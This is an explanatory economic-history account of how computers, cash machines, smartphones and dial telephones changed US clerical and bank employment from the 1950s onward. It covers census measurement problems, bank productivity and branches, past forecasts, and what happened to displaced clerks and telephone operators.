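The tables don't show what happened to bank bookkeepers, because they combine bookkeepers from every industry. Bank of America alone replaced about 2,500 bank bookkeepers with ERMA, yet the national total for all bookkeepers rose by 660,000 in the 1960s. The closest category is bookkeeping and billing machine operators, but the census may have listed many bank bookkeepers as bookkeepers instead. A clerk who switched from a bookkeeping machine to a computer may also have got a new job title while doing the same accounts.

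Something similar happened to stenographers, who took dictation in shorthand. Their number fell by 79 percent in 30 years. In 1950 there were 2.3 secretaries for each stenographer, and in 1980 there were 44. Offices were probably doing more dictation than before, but executives now spoke into a machine, and a secretary or a transcribing machine operator typed up the recording. The drop in the number of stenographers therefore overstates how much work was lost, though shorthand did become much less useful.

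The number of file clerks more than doubled in the 1960s, even as computers took over many files, but sources disagree about what happened next. The census shows a 17 percent fall in the 1970s, while the Current Population Survey shows a rise from 274,000 in 1972 to 332,000 in 1980, followed by a drop to 278,000 in 1982. Hunt and Hunt doubted the survey's figures for the last few of these years. The evidence shows that the rapid growth stopped, but not that the occupation shrank steadily.

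Eight occupations accounted for nearly all of the clerical job losses in the 1970s: typists, telephone operators, file clerks, stenographers, telegraph operators, and the operators of bookkeeping, calculating and tabulating machines. Together they lost about 530,000 jobs, almost half of them in typing. Total clerical employment rose by 5.3 million over the same decade.

### Why do the counts disagree?

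Comparing occupations over time is difficult because the Census Bureau changes its categories. To connect two censuses, it codes a sample of answers twice, under the old categories and the new. If 5 percent of the people in an old category fall into a different one under the new system, a researcher can move 5 percent of the old category's total there.

Hunt and Hunt had to convert the 1950 figures twice, first to the 1960 categories and then to those of 1970. Each conversion adds sampling error. The 1980 census was the hardest to match because it reorganized the whole system from 417 occupations into 503.

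The adjusted series still has some odd results. It shows a ninefold increase in typists, from 61,000 in 1950 to 548,000 in 1960. Most of this is probably an error in matching the categories, since typists are difficult to separate from secretaries and stenographers. The number of clerical workers without a specified occupation fell from 1.6 million in 1960 to 0.9 million in 1970, then rose to 1.9 million in 1980. Part of the growth in file clerks and bookkeepers in the 1960s may therefore only mean that the census identified the occupations of more clerical workers.

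The number of clerical supervisors apparently rose by 165 percent in the 1970s, from 399,000 to 1,057,000, partly because the census changed how it classified them. Before 1980 it had counted many supervisors of computer operators, for example, as computer operators. The 1980 census gave supervisors separate categories, but the Census Bureau could not reliably identify them in the 1970 answers. The Current Population Survey shows a rise of only 35 percent from 1972 to 1982. Since many of the new supervisors in 1980 would have been counted as ordinary clerks in 1970, some other groups probably grew more than the census figures show. For instance, the number of bookkeepers and other financial clerks grew by 8 percent under these categories.

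The 1982 figures are also misleading, because that year the Current Population Survey moved people who operated word processors from the typists' category to the keypunch operators'. The recorded number of keypunch operators rose from 248,000 to 364,000, and the number of typists fell from 1,031,000 to 942,000.

People also describe their own jobs generously, so household surveys show more accountants per bookkeeper than employers' reports do. And because these figures count people rather than hours, they can grow faster than the hours of clerical work. If a bank replaces one full-time teller with two half-time tellers, the number of tellers rises by one, but the hours worked stay the same.

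Most of these errors move people between clerical occupations, so they affect the total much less. Cashiers are the biggest exception, but clerical employment grew by about a third in the 1970s whether or not they are counted. The figures for small occupations and short periods are much less certain. Still, a fall of nearly 90 percent in the number of tabulating machine operators fits well with what insurers said in 1963 about their own staff.

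### The fall in 1982

By the Current Population Survey's count, there were 18,564,000 clerical workers in 1981 and 18,466,000 in 1982. This was a fall of only half a percent, but clerical employment had kept growing through earlier recessions. In 1975, for example, total employment fell while clerical employment rose by about 120,000. (The figures for 1971 also show a fall, but this came from a change of categories.)

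Secretaries account for most of the change. Their number rose by about 100,000 a year through the 1970s, fell by 97,000 between 1980 and 1982, and grew again in 1983 and 1984, though more slowly than before. Clerical workers' share of all jobs had risen in every earlier recession, because factories laid off production workers while offices kept their staff, but it barely rose in the recession of the early 1980s.

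## Why did clerical employment keep growing, and what ended the growth?

Clerical employment kept growing because the amount of office work grew faster than the amount each worker could do. In American banks the growth ended in the 1980s, when deregulation and new competitors pushed banks to cut costs, and output per hour began to rise quickly. But the number of bank tellers stayed roughly level through two decades of cash machines and fell steeply only after about 2010.

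### Output, output per hour and hours

The hours of work a business needs equal its output divided by its output per hour. For small yearly changes, this means that

growth in hours ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour.

From 1970 to 1983, output at American commercial banks grew by 4.7 percent a year and output per hour by 0.8 percent, so hours worked grew by 3.9 percent a year, according to Belitsky and colleagues. They measured output with an index of checking account transactions, loans and trust work, weighted by the labor each one took. Over the 13 years, output rose by about 82 percent, output per hour by about 11 percent and hours by about 64 percent. Employment rose by about as much as hours, from 949,000 in 1970 to 1.52 million in 1984.

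Faster growth in output per hour would have made a large difference here. The table shows how hours would have changed if output had still grown by 4.7 percent a year.

| Yearly growth in output per hour | Yearly growth in hours | Change in hours over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (actual) | 3.9% | +64% |
| 3% | 1.7% | +24% |
| 4.7% | 0% | none |
| 6% | −1.2% | −15% |

Output would probably have grown. Banks that saved so much labor could have charged less or offered more, and some of the extra business would have needed clerks. The lower rows therefore probably understate the hours banks would have needed.

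### Would demand have grown without computers?

Most of the growth from 1947 to 1964 in the number of checks the Federal Reserve handled came before banks could process checks automatically. The Federal Reserve handled about a quarter of all American checks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966), the number it handled grew by 6.0 percent a year from 1947 to 1957 and by 5.5 percent a year from 1957 to 1964. The share of these checks that carried a routing symbol in magnetic ink was only 19.5 percent in February 1961 and rose to 92.3 percent four years later.

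Growth was slower still in the following decades. The national total rose from 14 billion checks in 1961 to about 40 billion in 1984, or 4.7 percent a year. So check writing did not grow faster when machines made checks cheaper to process. Much of the growth probably came from rising population and incomes, and from people opening checking accounts for the first time.

Still, the growth might have slowed much more without computers, which probably did more to sustain it than to start it. Bank of America was already struggling to hire enough bookkeepers in the 1950s, and other banks might have raised their fees or turned away small customers if they had not computerized. Even in the early 1970s, bankers feared that the volume of checks would overwhelm them, until faster sorting machines arrived.

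Cheaper processing may have created some demand among small depositors. By the mid-1960s many banks offered special checking accounts with no minimum balance, which would have been hard to run profitably if each check took a lot of labor. Partly because of these accounts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of checking accounts to grow by 3.4 percent a year from 1965 to 1970, up from 3 percent in the previous five years. Even if cheaper processing caused the whole 0.4-point increase, that was small compared with the existing growth.

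To explain the growth of insurance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics pointed to more families, higher incomes, and more homes and cars to insure. States had also limited the kinds of insurance that a single company could sell. When they relaxed these rules, insurers merged and began to sell life, car and home policies together. Computers helped by letting a company put all three policies on one bill, but the law had to change first.

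The dollar value of life insurance in force rose by 74 percent between 1957 and 1964. That figure exaggerates the growth in office work, because a $20,000 policy takes no more billing than a $10,000 one.

### Services that used to cost too much

Computers were more directly responsible for some new services. Banks that didn't need their machines all day sold the spare time to other businesses. They prepared payrolls, reconciled companies' accounts and sent out bills for doctors, florists and druggists. By 1980, 39 percent of banks offered automatic payroll deposit and 44 percent offered automated account reconciliation.

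The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Structural Change in the U.S. Banking Industry* (1997) reports that banks' yearly investment in information technology equipment rose from $104 million in 1960 to more than $10 billion in 1994, and that complex financial innovations grew alongside it. At life insurers, actuaries used computers for calculations that had previously been too expensive, some of which helped the companies design new policies and rates.

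Something similar happened inside the office. Mark (1987), who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics' work on productivity and technology, wrote in *Technological change and employment* that managers had long wanted reports and analyses that were too slow and costly to prepare by hand. Computers made these affordable, and managers' requests for them created work. Many insurers with computers expected to need more general clerks, which the bureau thought was partly because of new ways of setting car insurance rates and new standards for accepting customers.

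Mark didn't estimate how many clerks this extra work employed. He also attributed clerical growth partly to ordinary business growth and to new occupations, such as tape librarian. The new occupations employed too few people to explain much of the growth. According to Mark, the United States in 1980 still had more people keeping books by hand than working in all computer-related occupations combined.

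### The spread of branches

The number of commercial bank branches rose 87 percent between 1970 and 1983, from 21,880 to 40,913, while the number of banks rose less than 10 percent. Even a branch with few customers needs some staff, so a bank with many branches uses more labor per transaction than one with a large central office. Belitsky and colleagues reported that some experts attributed part of the slow growth in output per hour to the branches.

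Employment rose almost exactly in line with the number of offices. Commercial banks had about 27 employees per office in 1970, counting main offices and branches. Dividing the 1984 workforce by the number of offices in 1983 also gives about 27.

This expansion began before banks had computers. The number of branches grew by 7.0 percent a year from 1947 to 1957, and by 8.7 percent a year from 1957 to 1964. Banks opened branches to compete for deposits. Until Congress began to remove the limits in 1980, federal rules capped the interest rates banks could pay on deposits, so a convenient location was one of the few things a bank could offer savers.

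Computers may have made branches somewhat cheaper to run, because bookkeeping could move to a central site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described a bank that had 600 bookkeepers when it began converting to computers. Within 18 months it had 150 bookkeepers and 122 data processing staff, a net reduction of 55 percent. Nearly all the lost jobs were in branches, and most of the new ones were at the computer center.

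The output index may also make banks look less productive than they were. It counts transactions, loans and trust work, so if a bank opened a branch that saved customers a half-hour trip, the index left out that convenience even though the productivity figures included the staff's hours.

### Why did output per hour grow so slowly?

Most banks cut the staff of the operations they computerized by 40 to 50 percent, but most bank employees worked in other operations. Suppose a bank has 100 employees, of whom 20 are bookkeepers, and a computer cuts the 20 to 11, leaving 91 employees. If the bank's staff then grows by 3.4 percent a year, the average for American banks from 1957 to 1964, it will have 100 employees again in about three years.

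The same problem limited how much labor machines saved in check handling, where proof machine operators still keyed in the amounts. If each check takes ten seconds of labor and keying takes four of them, a machine that does everything else still leaves four seconds of labor. The American Prospect (2003), a political magazine, described innovation in bank back offices as lagging for years after check-reading machines arrived, and as rapid only by the time of the article.

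Recessions also held down average growth in output per hour. In 1974 and 1980, banks' output fell but their hours rose by 6.3 and 4.4 percent, so output per hour dropped by more than 6 percent in each year. Banks evidently kept hiring through the slowdowns. New services that were more complex and took more time than the old ones had a similar effect.

Because output per hour grew slowly, computers didn't need to create much demand to make up for the jobs they eliminated. If computers produced the entire 0.8 percent yearly gain, they would have had to add only 0.8 points to the 4.7 percent growth in output, or about a sixth of it. They probably saved more labor than that, because the extra branches hid some of the saving. Most people in the industry believed that bank employment would have grown faster without the new equipment.

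### Why bank employment turned down

Clerical employment growth first showed signs of ending in the early 1980s. Commercial banks had 1,126,200 nonsupervisory workers in 1981 and slightly fewer in 1984, and this group includes most of the clerks. Total bank employment kept growing because banks were adding managers and other supervisors, whose share of employees rose from 20 percent in 1972 to 26 percent in 1984.

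In 1982 output rose by 4.5 percent and hours by 1.6 percent. In 1983 output rose by 9.6 percent while hours fell by 0.6 percent, so output per hour rose by about 10 percent. Some of this gain was a rebound from the recession, since lending picked up and banks could handle more business without more staff.

Within a few years total employment was falling too. The Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone* (1997) described a decade of shrinking payrolls in an industry that had long attracted people who wanted a safe job. An industry survey in American Banker's *Consolidation Where the Jobs Are* (mid-1990s) put commercial bank employment at 1.45 million, down from 1.52 million in 1984.

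In *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, another Bureau of Labor Statistics publication, Morisi (1996) attributed the change to interest rate deregulation, which began in 1980, and to competition from companies that weren't banks. Deregulation made banks compete for depositors on price, and more of them failed or merged. The surviving banks used computers to cut costs and offer new services, and they managed growing assets with fewer workers.

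New technology and mergers raised output per hour. A merged bank could, for example, run one bookkeeping center instead of two, or close one of two branches on the same street. Competition from other financial companies slowed the growth of banks' output. Banks had always had some reason to save labor, but having to pay more for deposits left them less money for staff and buildings.

Economists disagree about how much each cause mattered. *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), published in the Cleveland Fed's economic journal, found that technological change explained the fall in employment only at large banks and that acquisitions explained very little of it. The San Francisco Fed's *Employment and Wages in California's Financial Services Sector* suggests that technology may also have reduced employment indirectly, by encouraging mergers. Some systems cost a lot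 to set up whatever the volume of business, so banks have a reason to merge and share the cost. If acquisitions had little effect on employment, though, this indirect effect can't have been large.

Some of the work moved from branches to phone centers. In the 1990s banks encouraged customers to open accounts and apply for loans by telephone. One large bank, Fleet, received 6 million calls in 1991 and 30 million in 1995, not counting calls from customers it gained through mergers, according to the New York Fed. Phone centers let banks close some branches and open small ones in supermarkets, but the centers needed their own staff, who made up a growing share of the workers serving ordinary customers.

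### Cash machines and tellers

Cash machines threatened tellers more directly than any earlier computer. By the early 1980s they could reportedly handle 90 percent of the transactions a customer could make at a teller's window. By one estimate, however, only 30 percent of eligible customers used them. Machines in bank lobbies were unpopular because people who had already gone inside seemed to prefer a human teller. The most popular machines were on outside walls, where customers could use them at any hour.

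The number of ATMs rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015). Over the same years the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. This 5 percent increase was much smaller than the growth in total US employment, so tellers became a smaller share of all workers.

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, gave the best-known explanation. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In the average urban market, tellers per branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, according to the version of his argument on the trade website ATM Marketplace.

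New branches made up for most of the tellers lost at existing ones, according to these figures. A city with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers in 1988 would have had 143 branches with 13 tellers each in 2004, or 1,859 tellers, a fall of 7 percent. Rounding in the published figures could account for most of that fall, but any increase in the number of tellers must have come from something other than the new city branches, such as branches outside the cities.

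It's also uncertain whether cash machines caused the growth in branches. The economist Timothy Taylor accepted much of Bessen's account in *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015), but added that many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Branches were also growing faster before cash machines became common. The 87 percent increase from 1970 to 1983 averaged 4.9 percent a year, and the 43 percent increase from 1988 to 2004 averaged 2.3 percent. The first figure covers the whole country and the second only cities, but the comparison gives little reason to think that cash machines sped up the opening of branches.

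Cash machines may not have caused the whole fall in tellers per branch. Phone centers took over some of the work, and supermarket branches had small staffs from the start. Bessen's account is more convincing on why tellers survived than on how many jobs the machines created. Banks still wanted branches, and branches needed people to do what cash machines couldn't.

Sources also disagree about the number of tellers. According to *Moths to the Flame*, a book on computers, American banks shed almost 180,000 tellers between 1983 and 1993, more than a third of the total. This fits Econlife's figures only if banks had hired most of them back by 2002, or if the two counts cover different groups of workers. So large a loss is hard to believe without better evidence, because the number of branches was still growing. Small changes from year to year mean little in any of these series.

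The steep fall in teller jobs came later. There were about 600,000 tellers in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, and about 350,000 by the early 2020s, according to federal statistics. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the fall to the smartphone.

The difference between cash machines and phones helps explain the timing. A cash machine took over some of a teller's tasks, but customers still visited the branch for others. With a phone they could move money, pay bills and deposit checks without visiting, so banks could manage with fewer branches and fewer tellers in each. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* notes that the Check 21 Act, a 2003 federal law, helped make phone deposits possible. Phones probably weren't the only cause, since banks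 were also cutting costs after the 2008 financial crisis.

### What forecasters expected

When offices first bought computers in the mid-1950s, some experts predicted that many clerks would lose their jobs. Later forecasters gave figures and dates, so their predictions are easier to check.

Two of the forecasts in the table below come from books on the whole economy. One is a report on computerization that Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two French civil servants, wrote for President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in 1978. The other is *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, published in 1986 by Wassily Leontief, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, and Faye Duchin. It uses a model of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how many workers of each kind the United States would need as automation spread. The bank executives in the table are the 200 who answered a 1983 survey that Belitsky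 and colleagues cite.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1966 | Insurance office jobs grow 5–10% from 1965 to 1975, to 700,000–735,000 | Too low: total insurance employment grew by about a quarter |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1966 | Bank jobs grow from 764,400 in 1964 to over 900,000 in 1970 | Too low: commercial banks alone had 949,000 |
| Nora and Minc, 1978 | Computers could save up to 30% of jobs in French banks and insurers within about ten years | No such fall by the late 1980s |
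| Bank executives, 1983 | 17% fewer tellers and 19% fewer fully staffed branches by 1988 | Teller numbers stayed roughly level, and branches kept growing |
| Belitsky and colleagues, 1986 | 1.7 million commercial bank jobs in 1995 | Too high: about 1.45 million in the mid-1990s |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1986 | Clerical workers fall from 17.8% of all workers in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000 if automation spreads quickly | About 16%, counting cashiers |

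The 1966 insurance forecast was wrong about the number of jobs partly because it overestimated how quickly insurers would adopt new technology. The bureau assumed that the number of policies would keep growing at its recent rate and that growth in policies per office employee would at least double. It expected this gain to come largely from consolidated master files, which it thought most insurers with computers would have by 1970, but some still didn't have them in 1979.

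The bureau may also have expected too little growth in work that computers couldn't do. If the number of insurance adjusters and examiners grew steadily within each decade, it rose by about 50,000 between 1965 and 1975. That matches the midpoint of the bureau's forecast for all insurance office workers, though some adjusters worked outside the insurance companies.

Nora and Minc were right that banks would eventually need fewer people, but their estimate was too high for the ten years it covered. French banks took much longer than that to make the savings that computers allowed, and their staff numbers fell gradually in the 1990s.

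The bank executives' forecast was about 25 years early. After 2010 the number of tellers fell by far more than 17 percent. The executives were also probably wrong about the cause, because 58 percent of them named cash machines as the most important factor in the changes they expected at branches. Their forecast shows that even a short period is hard to predict from inside an industry, including for the people who would decide how many tellers to employ.

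Belitsky and colleagues expected the growth of bank employment to slow to 0.9 percent a year after 1984, bringing the total to 1.7 million in 1995. Employment fell instead, so the forecast was about 250,000 jobs too high. They also expected the number of tellers to rise by less than 3 percent over the same period, which was much closer to the outcome than the executives' forecast.

Leontief and Duchin correctly predicted that clerical workers would become a smaller share of the workforce. They projected a fall of six percentage points by 2000, but the share fell by only about two. It kept falling afterwards, so their mistake was mainly one of timing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated the decline. Mark reported in 1987 that the bureau still expected clerical jobs to grow about as fast as total employment, because the economy was shifting toward services, which employ more clerks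 than factories do.

Some of the best technical predictions were also the earliest. In 1966 the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote that banks might soon clear large checks between cities by transmitting copies, and that by 1975 this might cost less than moving the paper. Congress did not give banks a general legal basis for replacing paper checks with images until the Check 21 Act of 2003.

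## What happened to the clerks whose work was automated?

The first large American offices to install computers laid off almost nobody. They moved some of the affected clerks to other positions and left many vacancies unfilled. This protected existing staff, especially those with long service, but meant fewer openings for people looking for a first office job. Telephone operators, whose work had begun to disappear a generation earlier, did worse. Ten years after their city switched to dial telephones, the older ones were less likely to be working at all.

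### Twenty offices in the 1950s

The best evidence on clerks is still Weinberg's 1960 study of 20 private offices that had been running a large computer for at least a year by mid-1957. Such a computer cost over $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent. The offices represented more than half of the companies then using one for large-scale clerical work. Seven belonged to insurers and none to banks. The others belonged to companies such as utilities, airlines and manufacturers.

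At 18 of the offices, investigators used personnel records to follow everyone in the units that gave up work to the computer. They started six months before the installation and stopped a year after it. This is what happened to the 2,808 people with adequate records:

| Outcome after 18 months | All | Share | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 | 53.3% | 1,059 | 439 |
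| New position in the same unit | 552 | 19.7% | 460 | 92 |
| Moved to another unit | 279 | 9.9% | 218 | 61 |
| Moved to the computer unit | 52 | 1.9% | 46 | 6 |
| Quit | 328 | 11.7% | 322 | 6 |
| Retired or died | 42 | 1.5% | 3 | 39 |
| Took leave of absence | 35 | 1.2% | 34 | 1 |
| Discharged | 13 | 0.5% | 13 | 0 |
| Laid off | 9 | 0.3% | 9 | 0 |

The 25 percent cut in these units eliminated roughly 700 positions. The 427 people who left the company account for about 60 percent of that reduction. Another 331 transferred to other units, so 758 people left these units in all, and about 50 must have joined them from elsewhere. Without the transfers, the units would have had at least 275 more people than they needed.

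The computers also created jobs, but mostly for people from outside the affected units. The 20 offices had 915 employees in computer work, more than the number of positions the affected units lost. Only 52 of these employees came from those units, and few of the 52 had done routine clerical work. Companies recruited from their whole office staff and looked for experience in accounting or with tabulating machines. The computer staff were mostly men, and about 42 percent had a college degree, compared with 7 percent of employees in the affected units. Most of the 915 were planners and programmers, and some of them were presumably preparing to put more clerical work on the computer.

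### When can a company avoid layoffs?

A company can avoid layoffs if enough people leave to cover the gap between the growth in output per hour and the growth in workload. Suppose a unit has N employees. Its workload grows by a fraction g and its output per hour by a fraction p, so it now needs N × (1 + g) ÷ (1 + p) employees. If a fraction d of the staff leave and the company hires nobody, N × (1 − d) remain. The company can avoid layoffs if

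1 − d ≤ (1 + g) ÷ (1 + p),

which for small changes is roughly the same as d ≥ p − g.

One insurer in Weinberg's study took four days to prepare 141,000 premium bills before it had a computer, and two days to prepare 200,000 afterward. The time per bill fell by almost two-thirds, but the number of bills rose by 42 percent, so the total time fell by only half. If clerks' hours fell in the same proportion, a unit of 20 clerks would have needed 10, or about 7 if the number of bills had not grown.

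The next table shows how long a company would take to shrink a unit through attrition alone if it hired nobody and the same share of the remaining staff left each year.

| Share leaving each year | To cut staff by 25% | By 50% | By 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 years | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 40% | 0.6 years | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |

In Weinberg's units, 15 percent of the staff left in 18 months, or about 10 percent a year. At that rate, attrition alone would have taken almost three years to produce the 25 percent cut, so companies relied on transfers for the rest.

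Transfers were easy to arrange because the affected units had only about 5 percent of all office staff. In an office of 4,000 people, about the average in the study, 200 would have been in the affected units. If those units lost 50 positions and 30 of their people left, the company would have had to place 20. If people left the rest of the office at the same rate, it would have had about 570 vacancies over the same 18 months, so the 20 transfers would have filled fewer than 4 percent of them.

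### Why the companies had time

The companies also had a long time to prepare. On average, almost three years passed between the first serious study of a computer and its normal use. Companies took about 16 months to decide whether to buy one and then waited about 15 months for delivery. An official at one large company said that the changeover "never occurs between Friday evening and Monday morning." Even after the computer arrived, companies moved work to it one operation at a time.

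During this period many offices cut back on hiring throughout the building to leave vacancies for the clerks they needed to move. Some asked staff to work overtime instead of recruiting. One insurer staffed the units due to be computerized next with younger women and with men likely to be drafted, reasoning that they would probably leave anyway.

Managers counted on young women to quit. Skousen quotes a newspaper report of a consultant who jokingly called this the "A & P method," for attrition and pregnancy. The report also gives an estimate that one in three women in office jobs quit every year. The rate in the units Weinberg studied was much lower, partly because he followed a fixed group of people, so a clerk who joined after the study began and left six months later would raise a company's turnover but wouldn't appear in his figures.

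Most of the companies also promised that nobody would lose a job or take a pay cut because of the computer. At one company, some departments accepted people they didn't particularly need because the president had announced that there would be no layoffs.

Seven of the offices had unions, and their contracts generally gave preference to employees with longer service. One contract required 90 days' notice before the company put more work on the computer. A railroad went furthest, agreeing not to cut a displaced office worker's pay for up to five years, depending on length of service, and to pay benefits or a lump sum to anyone it laid off. Because these terms applied only to workers displaced by the computer, the railroad and the union had to negotiate over who had lost a position to the computer and who had lost it to a fall in business.

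### Who bore the cost?

The job cuts mostly hurt people the companies would otherwise have hired. Companies laid off few clerks and made nearly all of the reduction by hiring fewer outsiders. Transfers also reduced hiring, because a transferred clerk usually filled a vacancy that might have gone to a recruit. The jobs that disappeared were mainly routine and low-paid, the kind that companies often gave to school leavers.

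No survey counted the school leavers who missed out on these jobs. Many probably found office work elsewhere, since clerical employment was still growing quickly nationally. But their chances depended on growth at other employers, a problem that has come up again with young people and AI.

Part-time and temporary staff also had little protection. Several offices cut part-time work after the computer arrived. Some filled vacancies during the changeover with temporary workers, particularly married women, so that permanent employees could have the jobs later. At one unionized company, new recruits knew when they accepted their positions that they would have to give them up if clerks from the affected units needed them. The count of nine layoffs would leave out many of these people, because it includes only those who were in the affected units six months before the installation.

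Older clerks were the safest. Of the 644 employees aged 45 or over, only seven quit or took leave, and 68 percent kept the same position, compared with 49 percent of younger staff. But companies promoted only 19 percent of them, compared with 35 percent of the younger group. Some of this gap is normal, because many older clerks had already reached the highest grade they were likely to get.

Older clerks had a harder time getting the computer jobs. People aged 45 or over made up 23 percent of the affected units but only 10 percent of the computer staff. The companies brought in 173 people from outside for computer work, all under 45. Many personnel officials thought that older employees learned more slowly and adapted less easily, although many also considered them more responsible. Some qualified older employees didn't want to apply. To reassure applicants who had been out of school for a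 long time, one company promised not to show their test results to their supervisors.

Some workers who were protected from layoffs still lost standing. One tabulating machine operator with 23 years' service at an insurer moved to a routine clerical job several grades lower, at the same salary. About 5 percent of the 176 supervisors in the affected units moved to routine clerical or machine work. They kept their pay, but Weinberg thought they had probably lost prestige.

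Supervisors were hard to place because most companies filled supervisory jobs by promotion, and department heads didn't want another large salary in their budgets. The personnel staff at one company suggested appointing more supervisors where possible. At an insurer, some supervisors who felt the change had lowered their status were reluctant to explain their procedures to the new computer unit.

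Some clerks could keep their jobs only by moving. One company offered about 30 people transfers to an office in another city. Only about a quarter accepted, and the company later found other positions for the rest.

### The bookkeepers at Bank of America

Weinberg's study doesn't include Bank of America, where Pantelidou counts 2,500 bookkeepers replaced by ERMA. In February 1962 a senior analyst at the bank wrote to Skousen that "not even one person lost his job," directly or indirectly, because of automation. Michigan National Bank told him the same about its staff. According to a trade magazine that Skousen cites, Bank of America added 1,300 employees in 1960, and 45 percent of its former bookkeepers moved to better-paid jobs.

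The bank had an interest in looking good, but its turnover makes the claim plausible. At the 1956 turnover rate of 78 percent, it would have lost more than half its bookkeepers within a year without hiring replacements. The real decline would have been slower, because longer-serving employees are less likely to quit than new recruits. Still, the bank took several years to extend ERMA to nearly all its branches, so many of the women who kept its accounts in 1957 had probably left before the machine reached them. The figure of 2,500 is therefore a better guide to the number of positions than to the number of people who had to find other work.

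It's less clear what happened to the 55 percent of former bookkeepers who didn't move to better-paid positions. Some probably moved to jobs at the same pay. Skousen suggested that bookkeepers could work in the computer center, become tellers or verify the signatures on checks, which machines couldn't yet do. Others may have quit because they disliked the new job, and the bank wouldn't have counted them as losing their jobs to automation.

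### Reasons for doubt

Weinberg's results are probably close to the best case for clerks. The offices he studied belonged to some of the country's largest companies, which had agreed to cooperate and were mostly in fast-growing industries. The study period, 1955 to mid-1957, was prosperous. Some of the quits, transfers and promotions would have happened without a computer, and there was no comparison group to show how many. He also did not study competitors that may have lost business because they had no computer.

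A year was also too short to see the full effect. Some officials said that many staff changes happen more than a year after installation, and most of the companies planned to put more work on their computers. At one company, business shrank, and at the end of 1958 it laid off some of the clerks whose work had gone to the computer. It followed seniority rules and paid severance benefits under the union contract. The condition above no longer held there, because the workload was shrinking and too few people were leaving to offset the lost jobs.

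The union officials whom Weinberg's team interviewed accepted computers but expected trouble. Officials of one office workers' union predicted "relocation of employees and some hardship." They wanted training for existing staff and fair pay for the new jobs, and they promised to speak up for older employees at risk of being pushed out. Another union had won a clause that promised retraining, and later asked for clearer wording so that the clause would cover every clerk affected by later uses of the computer as well as the first.

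Ida Hoos, a sociologist who wrote *The Sociological Impact of Automation in the Office* (1960), studied offices in the San Francisco Bay Area around 1960 and was more critical of the change than Weinberg. *Workers Face Office Automation*, an article from the activist scientists' group Science for the People, cites a 1960s federal study in which 70 percent of the new automated jobs at a large bank were low-rated. Weinberg found the new jobs at the top of the office pay scale, but he left keypunch operators out of his count of computer staff, which may explain much of the disagreement.

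Personnel records also show little about how the clerks felt. Weinberg reported that a few people had quit because they disliked their new positions, but he didn't have a number. In Britain, for *The Computer and the Clerk* (1967), Mumford and Banks surveyed administrative staff in departments about to get a computer, studied how managers carried out the change, and then surveyed the staff again. One of their cases was a bank setting up a computer center. A second survey can pick up resentment among people who stayed, while Weinberg's figures would show only whether they had changed positions.

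### Telephone operators, ten years later

The best long-term evidence on clerical workers displaced by machines comes from an earlier technology, the automatic telephone switch. Until about 1920, operators connected nearly every American telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, introduced dial telephones and automatic switching in over half of the national network, one city or exchange at a time. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. When a city switched to dial, the number of young operators there fell by 50 to 80 percent.

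Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed individual telephone operators from one census to the next. Women are hard to trace in old censuses because most changed their names when they married, so the economists used family trees that people had built on a genealogy website, which often connect a woman's records before and after her marriage. They linked about 27,000 operators in cities of up to 100,000 people this way. They compared each operator with working women from the same neighborhood who were similar in age, marital status and background, and compared cities that switched to dial with cities that didn't.

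In cities that kept their switchboards, operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than similar women to be operators ten years later. The switch to dial cut that gap by about 8 points, or a third. The effect was largest for women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job. Among them, the switch reduced the chance of still being an operator by 12 to 14 points and the chance of working at all by about 7 points.

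Displaced operators who kept working often moved to lower-paid occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross scored each occupation by what women in it typically earned in 1940. The average score of displaced operators who were still working fell 5 percent over the decade, while that of similar women rose 8 percent. The effects on younger operators' employment were smaller and less certain, because most of them would have left the job within ten years anyway.

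The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities for a 1933 report, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarize. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs elsewhere, including in shops, offices and factories, and 27 had no job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

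Attrition alone was not enough to protect these women, because the exchange needed a full staff to handle calls until the day it switched to dial, and the switch took only a few minutes. AT&T's operators left at up to 40 percent a year and a city usually needed two or three years to prepare for dial, so a hiring freeze could otherwise have removed half of the staff or more before the switch. An insurer could let its billing unit shrink gradually as it moved the work over.

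Transfers were also harder for telephone operators than for the clerks in Weinberg's units. Operators made up about half of AT&T's workforce in the early 1920s, while the clerks made up about 5 percent of their offices. The switch to dial raised an operator's chance of having another kind of job in the telephone industry by only about 1 percentage point.

Young women who entered the labor market after the switch to dial did much better than the older operators. Dial telephones eliminated almost 2 percent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in a typical city. Because turnover was high, many more of them had worked as operators early on, and the loss may have closed off an entry-level job for 10 to 15 percent of the women born around 1900. Yet their employment rate didn't fall. More of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants, and Feigenbaum and Gross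 found no evidence that wages fell in these jobs. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not previously employed any.

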